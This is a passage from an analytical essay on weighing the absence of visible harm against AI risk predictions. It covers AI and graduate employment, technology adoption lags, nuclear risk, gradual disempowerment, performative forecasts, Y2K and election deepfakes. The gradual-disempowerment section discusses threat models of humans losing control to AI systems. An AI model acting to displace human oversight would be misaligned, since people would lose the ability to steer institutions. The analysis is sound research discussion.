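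Suppose employers became less keen to hire recent graduates because school and university closures left them less prepared. Exposed occupations have a larger share of graduates, so they would show a decline that AI did not cause. The share of graduates would then be a confounder, and the smaller estimate of about 9 points would be closer to the truth.

Alternatively, language models may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. AI would then directly reduce demand for graduates, and controlling for education would hide part of its effect. In that case, the larger estimate of about 18 points would be better.

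The payroll data can't easily distinguish between these, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Few occupations with similar shares of graduates therefore differ greatly in exposure. The estimates also become imprecise. With all three controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, which is consistent with a large effect or none.

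One comparison suggests that education isn't the whole explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment grew in those least exposed to AI and declined in those most exposed, and this gap extended to workers up to the age of 30. Bad teaching during the pandemic can hardly explain why firms hired fewer people for jobs that don't require a degree.

Remote work is another plausible cause, perhaps because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Controlling for remote work makes little difference in the ADP payroll data. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts, found that controlling for it greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to copy their method on the payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from differences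 in the data. One difference is that Lambert and Schindler identified junior staff by their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to use age.

### Do other data show the same gap?

ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average American employer, and they employ more people in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

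The results from the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did slightly worse than others in the payroll data and much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the payroll sample, a spillover that would not appear in ADP's records. Either way, the 19% figure may describe office work at large firms fairly well but still be wrong for the country.

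In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when they thought it most likely to appear. Graduates usually start looking for work in the summer, when unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu also argue that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effects on graduates to be visible. But unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in June, July or August 2026 compared with previous summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate was almost two points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

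This is evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against the canaries result, since a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among new graduates with the most exposed degrees. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. If a fifth of new graduates had such degrees (an invented figure), a 5-point fall among them would reduce employment among all new graduates by only one point. A change that small is hard to detect in the survey Fairlie and Wu used, which includes few people of any one age and background.

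Studies of people who use AI have mostly found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records, and their 2025 paper found effects on earnings and working hours very close to zero, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet. Employment of young workers did fall in jobs exposed to AI, as in the United States, but workplaces that adopted AI did not account for the decline. Frank and colleagues report that a second round in 2026 again found no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them.

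The Danish studies measure AI use directly, so they avoid the main weakness of exposure scores. However, Danish employers may behave differently from American ones, and the earnings of people who already have jobs are weak evidence about people who weren't hired. The finding that workplaces adopting AI did not account for the decline is more relevant to hiring.

One American study with a similar design found the opposite. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for specialists in generative AI, and compared them with firms that had not. From 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell relative to the other firms. Frank and colleagues object that overall junior employment had already begun to flatten in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

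In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people use Claude for them. They found no effect on employment, but they estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in heavily exposed occupations after 2023. The canaries study found almost the reverse, with changes in employment but not in base pay. Comparing whole occupations would tend to hide a decline confined to the youngest workers, so both employment results can be right. The wage result is harder to attribute to AI because it was strongest for service workers and the lowest paid, and absent among top earners, although Claude is mostly useful for office work.

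Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studied the economy as a whole. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. Their first results showed a broadly stable mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment.

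Yale's findings are strong evidence against claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment. But even if AI caused the entire gap in the payroll data, the missing jobs would amount to less than 1% of employment at ADP's firms, a loss that would be easy to miss in a study of the whole labour market.

### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

Companies' own explanations for job cuts may not be reliable evidence. Many companies have publicly blamed AI, but Frank and colleagues discuss the suspicion that some of this is "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs that were really due to poor results or overhiring during the pandemic. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its managers made a mistake.

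Companies may also avoid mentioning AI because they fear bad publicity or want their remaining staff to cooperate with new tools. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of firms that cut jobs because of AI say so, and that 40% of firms that cut jobs for other reasons also blame AI. An announcement that blames AI would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AI was behind the cuts should raise it to only about 27%.

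Even an honest manager may not know whether the firm would have made the same cuts without AI. Announcements also concern layoffs, whereas the payroll data point to a fall in hiring, and firms rarely announce that they have decided to recruit fewer graduates.

Managers' opinions about AI aren't a reliable guide to their hiring either. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers had underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. After seeing evidence of what AI could do, the employers raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans accordingly. Instead, they expected higher productivity, more training and new roles.

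### Which evidence moved the two sides?

The canaries team has publicly changed its position more than any other. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure to AI had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models became widespread, and that poor schooling during the pandemic did not drive their results. By August 2026, they reported that exposed occupations had followed a different path during the pandemic, and that controlling for education halved the gap. They now call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet tell whether AI is the cause.

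Another year of data helped their case in other ways. The gap did not close when interest rates fell from their peak. Frank and colleagues have also qualified their evidence. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs had seemed to take longer to find work than their classmates, which reversed the usual pattern, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers observed every class for the same length of time. They say their conclusion applies to 2022 to 2025 and is not a forecast.

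The table sets out how well the two main explanations fit the evidence.

| Observation | AI replaces beginners' work | Higher interest rates cut hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts for exposed jobs fell from spring 2022 | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Junior and senior adverts fell together | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Only the youngest workers fell behind | Good fit | Good fit, because of ageing |
| Hiring stayed low after rates began to fall | Good fit | Poor fit |
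| Losses were greatest where AI automates tasks | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Adopting workplaces in Denmark did not account for the decline | Poor fit | Good fit |

Neither explanation fits every row, so a mixture is more likely than either alone. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom could have started the slump in 2022, and AI could have helped prolong it from 2024. No study has yet measured how much each contributed.

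Economists on both sides agree that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. This doesn't refute Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark about labour displacement, because it gave no date or size. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific claim in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Most of the 19% shortfall already existed two months after he spoke. Even if AI caused all of it, and the shortfall kept growing by about four percentage points a year, it would reach only about 35% by mid-2030.

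## How much can a few years of observation show?

The payroll records in the jobs dispute cover only about three and a half years since ChatGPT came out. That was long enough to show that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment. But many structural predictions concern effects that might take decades to appear, or harms so rare that most people would never see one. On one account, conditions improve before they get worse.

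### Electric factories

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Reed College, *Case of the Day*). He was right about the statistics, since US output per hour of work grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997 (Issues in Science and Technology, *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*). One explanation Triplett (1999) considers in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* is that computers were still too small a part of the economy for anyone to expect a large effect. Another is that statisticians measure the output of services badly.

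In 1990 the economist Paul David offered a historical explanation, comparing the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, which had also taken decades to raise productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that output in American manufacturing, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity supplied about 10% of factory power in 1900, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

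Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Heavy shafts and belts carried power from a steam engine or water wheel to every machine in their buildings, and scrapping a plant that still worked didn't pay. Many owners just added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The large gains came when firms built new plants with a separate motor for each machine. These plants could be single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and staff could alter one department without stopping the rest. *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on David's work, adds that a new technology may seem to hurt productivity at first, because firms spend money on equipment and learning before their output rises.

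But other things changed along with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s industrial workers' hourly pay was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than it had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier and kept their workers for longer. David and Wright think electricity and these changes together caused the surge, which would mean it was delayed partly because the other changes had not happened yet.

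The gains also appeared much sooner in some places than in the national figures. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries with high and low energy use in counties nearer to and further from early hydroelectric plants, and found that electricity raised output per worker quickly. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied individual factories in North Carolina and found that those that electrified became more productive than those that did not.

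Early national figures are a poor test of AI's effects, because a quick gain in a few factories barely changes a national total. But the heaviest users of AI should show its effects years before the country as a whole does. If they don't, lag is a much less convincing explanation for the lack of evidence.

### Does faster adoption shorten the wait?

People have taken up AI quickly, but estimates of how many use it vary widely. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), Allen compared, for the Federal Reserve, three surveys from late 2025. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), gives a fourth estimate.

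| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| Workers whose firms use AI (Census Bureau) | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose firms use AI (survey of executives) | 78% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their jobs every day of the previous week | 12% |

Allen thinks the surveys differ mainly because most firms are small, while large firms employ most people and adopt AI more often. But the second and fourth rows both account for firm size and still differ by 46 points. Firm size therefore seems to explain only about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. The rest may come from how the surveys word their questions and who answers them.

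The wording of a survey question affects how much AI adoption it measures. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and in September fewer than 10% of firms said yes. In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and by the end of the year the figure was 18%. Someone who missed the change would think adoption had nearly doubled in three months. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the latest figure is 25.0%, and that 28.2% of businesses expect to be using AI within six months.

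AI use at work is still shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of work tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

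The history of electricity suggests that a technology's main effects on productivity may come after it is widely adopted. Electricity already supplied half of all factory power in 1919, when the surge in productivity was only beginning, because owners still had to rebuild their factories around it. Firms that adopt AI don't have to rebuild, so they can probably reorganise faster, but some obstacles will remain. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although a common exposure measure predicts 61%, and the St. Louis Fed's economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes in work of this kind.

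So faster adoption probably shortens the wait, but nobody knows by how much. There are already some signs of an effect. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used AI more, in both Europe and the United States. It did not establish that AI was the cause, and it found no clear link between AI use and employment.

Anyone who attributes the absence of visible harm to lag should say how long the lag is likely to be, because otherwise they could give the same explanation indefinitely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 50% confident that a harmful effect is real. They think that if it is real, it has a 30% chance of being visible by 2026 and an 80% chance by 2036. If it isn't real, the chance of a false alarm is 5% at either date. Seeing nothing by 2026 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74,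 which should lower their confidence to 42%. Seeing nothing by 2036 has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which should lower it from 50% to 17%.

Solow's remark is also a warning to sceptics. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, so anyone who had concluded in 1987 that computers would never matter was shown to be wrong within about ten years.

### The cause keeps changing

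In 1910, electric motors mostly turned factories' existing shafts, but by 1929 many motors each drove a single machine. A careful study of electricity's effects in 1910 could have badly underestimated its effects in 1929. Studies of AI face the same problem on a shorter timescale. The models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, and people use them for different work, so we may learn little about how current models are affecting the labour market from even a sound study of workers who had the 2023 models.

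Although there are four years of data since ChatGPT's release, there are only months of data on the models that firms use now. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about three years as a whole, so their survey could easily have missed an effect that began in the last few months.

This counts against believers as much as sceptics. If early chatbots did harm mainly because they made so many mistakes, better ones might do less harm. A believer can fairly respond to one study that found no effect by saying the next models will be different, but that reply gets weaker each time. If researchers find no effect from three successive generations of models, each much more capable than the last, it becomes harder to believe that capability drives the harm.

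### Eight years without a nuclear war

The prediction about nuclear instability is hard to test both because of the lag and because the harm is so rare. Even if the effect began at once, a few years without the harm would be very weak evidence against the prediction.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year without AI, and someone claims that AI doubles it to 2%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. If the years are independent, the chance of eight years without a war is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, if the claim is true, and 0.99⁸, or about 92%, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is:

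(0.98/0.99)⁸ ≈ 0.92

About eight years have passed without a nuclear war since Dafoe published his research agenda. On that evidence, someone who gave the claim a 50% chance should now give it 48%. If AI began to affect the risk only three years ago, the likelihood ratio is 0.97.

The world would have to go about 227 years without a nuclear war for the ratio to fall to one tenth, which would be fairly strong evidence. The table shows how the number of years changes with other assumptions.

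| Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Ratio after eight quiet years | Quiet years for a ratio of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.99 | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.92 | About 227 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.47 | About 24 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.39 | About 20 |

The third row shows that bold claims are much easier to test. Someone who said in 2018 that AI would immediately raise the risk tenfold should already be noticeably less confident.

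Even a nuclear war would not settle whether the claim is true. A war is only twice as likely in any given year if the claim is true, so seven years without a war followed by a war would give a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If records of why leaders escalated survived, they would be far more informative than the war itself.

The last row of the table suggests that we could learn faster by studying something more common than war, such as near misses. Suppose that near misses happen at random, on average once every two years without AI and once a year with it. Over eight years we should expect four without AI and eight with it. The likelihood ratio for the claim that AI doubles near misses would be about 4.7 if eight happened and about 0.3 if only four did. Either result would be much stronger evidence than eight years without a war.

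Near misses are a poor proxy for war. Governments keep them secret, sometimes for years. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the outside world did not learn of it until the 1990s. A rise in reported near misses might mean only that governments had become more open or had installed more sensors, or it might come from a territorial dispute unrelated to AI. Near misses could also become more common while war became less likely, for example if AI raised more false alarms but also helped officers dismiss them.

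Force posture, meaning how a country arranges its weapons and how ready they are, is another possible proxy. A government that feared for its second-strike forces might keep more missiles on alert, move them around more often or build more submarines. Researchers can see some of this in satellite images and budgets, and it bears directly on the first link in the nuclear chain, from better tracking to fear. But a government might do the same things because a rival had built more missiles or better defences. Even if AI were the reason, the effect on risk could go either way, because missiles on high alert make a mistaken launch easier, while harder-to-find submarines make deterrence more stable.

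Researchers can therefore use proxies to test individual links in the chain well before a war happens, but they still have to show that each proxy is connected to war and that AI caused it to change.

### When things improve first

With nuclear war, the early years contain almost no evidence. With gradual disempowerment, they may contain plenty of evidence that points the wrong way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

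1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, people will have less influence of both kinds, and these systems may drift away from what people want.
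4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one spreads to the others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence policy.
6. If all of them drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

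Humans could lose control without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it, because firms and governments that keep humans in charge would lose to those that don't.

The third step has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live off oil revenue and so depend less on taxes, which can make them less responsive to their citizens' wishes. But even those governments need human soldiers and officials, so they are at best a mild version of what the argument predicts.

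Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the economic part with a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed period. In the model, wages rise at first because cheap machine work makes people more valuable while some essential tasks still need them. Wages then collapse before automation is complete, because too many workers compete for the few such tasks left.

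If the model is right, rising wages in the next few years are weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that wages have a 70% chance of rising over the next five years if the argument is correct, and an 80% chance if AI instead makes workers permanently more productive. A rise would then multiply the odds of the first view over the second by 0.70/0.80, or about 0.9. General prosperity is also weak evidence, since Kulveit and colleagues think it might mask the shift in economic power.

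But the two views eventually predict different things. Suppose AI can do nearly all paid work and wages are still rising. That outcome might have a 10% chance if the argument is correct and an 80% chance if it is not, a ratio of about 0.13. The model's defenders can therefore say what would refute it without naming a year, by specifying how much of the work AI must be able to do before wages should have fallen. If they refuse to specify this, they can always say that the fall in wages is still to come.

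Other measures, such as labour's share of income, should also diverge before wages do. Suppose national income rises from 100 to 200 while total pay rises from 60 to 80. Workers are better off, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 40%. Labour's share of US income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a lasting fall of that size would be easy to notice. It would be some evidence for their argument, though automation could also reduce labour's share without people losing control of the economy.

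### Is gradual disempowerment a separate risk?

In a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson raises several objections, including that people will still own things when they no longer earn wages. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Davidson expects this to leave a small number of people extremely rich and powerful, which would be bad but would not disempower humanity.

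One reply in the paper's defense is that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded. If the analogy holds, we should expect open conflict on the way to disempowerment, which would be much easier to observe than a slow change in who makes decisions.

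Davidson also argues that the convincing versions of the story rely on either misaligned AI or power concentrating in a few hands, so gradual disempowerment is more a way of looking at those two risks than a separate one. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. He guesses that a future where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The reply is that an AI system could be aligned to an institution and not to any person in it, so officials end up approving decisions they no longer make. Davidson tried to build the best version of the argument himself and found it more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought the outcome was not very likely.

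This dispute affects what would count as evidence. If Davidson is right, a fall in labour's share of income is as much evidence of rule by a few owners as of humans losing control. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. If so, a rise in the share of decisions made by AI, which Kulveit and colleagues propose to track, is not in itself evidence of harm.

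He also objects that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond as it develops, so he sees less need to work on it now. This is persuasive if the early signs are bad, but less so if wages and growth look healthy until late in the process, because voters and politicians will have little reason to act before then. The objection therefore depends partly on whether anyone is measuring something more revealing than wages.

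### When silence counts

A lack of visible harm is evidence against a prediction if the prediction made visible harm likely by now. The clearest case is a prediction with a deadline, such as one by Andrew Critch that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Critch sees a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

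Whatever fails to happen before 2030 will be only weak evidence against this forecast. Critch gave a 40% chance that this scenario would play out by 2050. If people are still alive and well then, the likelihood ratio between Critch's forecast and one that ruled the scenario out will be about 0.6, leaving other risks aside. That is modest evidence against such a dramatic claim, but it is much stronger than the evidence that eight years without a nuclear war provides about whether the risk has doubled.

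A prediction without a deadline can also fail if it implies an effect so large that researchers should have seen it already. Suppose a study would detect an effect of the predicted size 90% of the time, and would report one by mistake 5% of the time. Finding nothing is then about 0.11 times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't (0.10/0.95). For a small study that would detect the effect only 20% of the time, the ratio is about 0.84 (0.80/0.95), so finding nothing is very weak evidence against the prediction.

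National employment figures can be strong evidence against a claim of mass unemployment, but not against a claim of small job losses. Harm might also fail to appear because people heeded the warning. The absence of visible harm by 2026 is almost no evidence against the hedged claims of 2019, which never implied that anything would be visible by then.

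## What if the warning changed the outcome?

A harm may fail to appear because people heard the warning and acted on it. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) called such a self-defeating prediction a "suicidal prophecy". The essay itself is about the opposite case, in which a false belief becomes true because people act on it.

Merton imagines a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors take out their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. Anyone who believed the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that it was true. Astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

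### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) expresses this idea mathematically. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a harm has a 60% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it. Every ten points in a published forecast lead people to take precautions that cut the chance by five points, so:

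actual chance = 60% − (forecast ÷ 2)

Suppose a forecaster publishes 60%, and people react in a way that lowers the actual chance to 30%, so the forecast looks far too high. If the forecaster then corrects it to 30%, people relax and the chance rises to 45%. Further corrections settle at 40%, the only forecast that is accurate after people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues call this property performative stability. They prove that repeated corrections lead to a stable forecast if people's reactions are mild enough and the penalty for errors has a suitable mathematical form. In this example, the corrections would swing further and further apart if each ten-point increase in the forecast cut the actual chance by more than ten points.

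According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that people's reactions to forecasts made reliable economic forecasting impossible. Later scholars showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accurate forecasts are often undesirable. In the example, the accurate forecast of 40% leaves people in more danger than the inaccurate forecast of 60%.

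A fairer way to judge a warning is to treat it as an estimate of the risk if nobody acts on it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) takes this approach to predictions that prompt prevention, such as alerts about intensive-care patients. By this standard, the 60% forecast was right, but its author needs some way to show what would have happened without the warning.

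### The ozone layer and the millennium bug

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. In 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs, and most of the ozone layer is still there.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which nobody gave the warning and production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2065 the midsummer sun at northern middle latitudes burns skin in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

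Newman and colleagues' model had already reproduced past measurements of ozone and chlorine well, apart from slightly overestimating ozone, and a simpler model gave similar results for the world without controls. The assumption that people would keep increasing CFC production by 3% a year is less secure. Over 91 years, that growth would multiply production almost fifteenfold, and companies might have found substitutes or noticed the damage long before then. But production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974. Newman and colleagues point out that the simulation passes through a wide range of CFC levels, so a reader who expects slower growth can look at the ozone losses at a lower level. Because the simulated world has no early warning, the comparison measures the effect of everything people did in response to the warning, including anything they would have done without a treaty.

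The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is much harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent heavily on repairs, as much as $500 billion worldwide by the highest estimates, and almost nothing serious went wrong. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

Both sides rely on comparisons between countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, calculated Y2K spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. Adjusted spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the center found no significant differences in outcomes. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the money was wasted. He points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, that Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and that many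 small American firms seem to have fixed problems as they arose. None of them suffered serious failures.

Some defenders of the repairs reply that countries that spent little depended less on computers. Quiggin finds this absurd for Italy, and adds that older systems should have been the most vulnerable. A better reply is that late starters benefited from work done elsewhere. The cost of repairing a line of code fell from between $1 and $2 in 1996 to a few cents, and early starters had already found out which machines were safe. If so, comparing Sweden with Bulgaria shows what Sweden's extra spending achieved once others had done much of the work, but not what would have happened if nobody had done any. The same spillover problem affects studies of AI and jobs. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have waited and copied others too, which is a good argument against Australia's spending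 but not against every country's.

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the roughly $100 billion in American spending had been necessary. It also listed real faults, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, and noted that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found many. But its evidence shows that part of the warning was badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

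The Y2K bug was real, but the worst forecasts were exaggerated and some of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted. Nobody can say how much, because there was no trusted model of how computers and the people who ran them would have coped without the repairs. The ozone warnings were easier to assess because chlorine destroys ozone in the same way whatever people believe. Scientists could check that chemistry against measurements and had to guess only the amount of CFCs that companies would otherwise have produced.

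### What did people count after the 2024 elections?

Before the 2024 US election, experts warned that generative AI could flood voters with fabricated images and recordings, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Someone who fakes a candidate's voice is misusing AI, but the wider claim that easily made fakes will make people stop trusting real evidence is structural, because no single faker could cause or prevent that loss of trust.

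*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the most detailed count. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For instance, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

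Other counts were also low:

| Who counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| German Marshall Fund | 133 deepfakes related to 2024 elections worldwide |
| Alan Turing Institute | 27 AI-made items that went viral during the 2024 European elections |
| News Literacy Project | In the US election, "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI content |

According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*, the Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI affected the European election results, partly because the viral items mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of the political deepfakes in their database were deceptive, even during election periods.

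These databases contain only fakes that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that theirs may have many gaps. A convincing fake in a private chat group would be unlikely to appear in any of them. Their cost argument is also weaker for large numbers of fakes. Without AI, 10,000 fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million. With AI, they might cost $10,000, based on the $1 cost of one notorious fake recording. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the main constraint is getting people to see false content, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

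Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 US midterms than in 2024, so 2024 was clearly a test of much lighter use. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gives the totals as of early October. Later that month, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) put the number of ads at more than 200, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that spending in the previous election cycle had been close to zero. These figures don't show how many ads were deceptive or whether they changed any votes.

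### Wrong, prevented or still to come?

The simplest explanation for the lack of obvious AI disruption in the 2024 elections is that the warning was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so a larger supply changes little. They had predicted this before the elections, which makes their explanation more credible. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* adds that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* agrees that the worst predictions did not come true, but warns that there is too little data to conclude that AI had no effect.

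Countermeasures may also have limited the harm from AI fakes. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* credits a forewarned public and quick corrections. When Donald Trump posted fake images suggesting that Taylor Swift supported him, journalists soon corrected them, and Swift later said the fakes had contributed to her decision to say publicly how she would vote. A recording that imitated Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. It took only 20 minutes to make, but the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt.

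Punishment may have deterred people from imitating the fake call from the president, or they may have doubted that anyone would believe such a call. To find out which, we would have to look at places where fakers were unlikely to be punished. Kapoor and Narayanan say that, to their knowledge, AI misinformation had much less impact than feared in every country that voted in 2024. Enforcement surely varied among those countries, so this is some evidence against the deterrence explanation, but nobody measured the impact in the same way everywhere.

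Several of the safeguards were also weak in 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made media, even their own. Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI. If fakes turn out to have done little harm in the midterms, disclosure can hardly be much of the reason.

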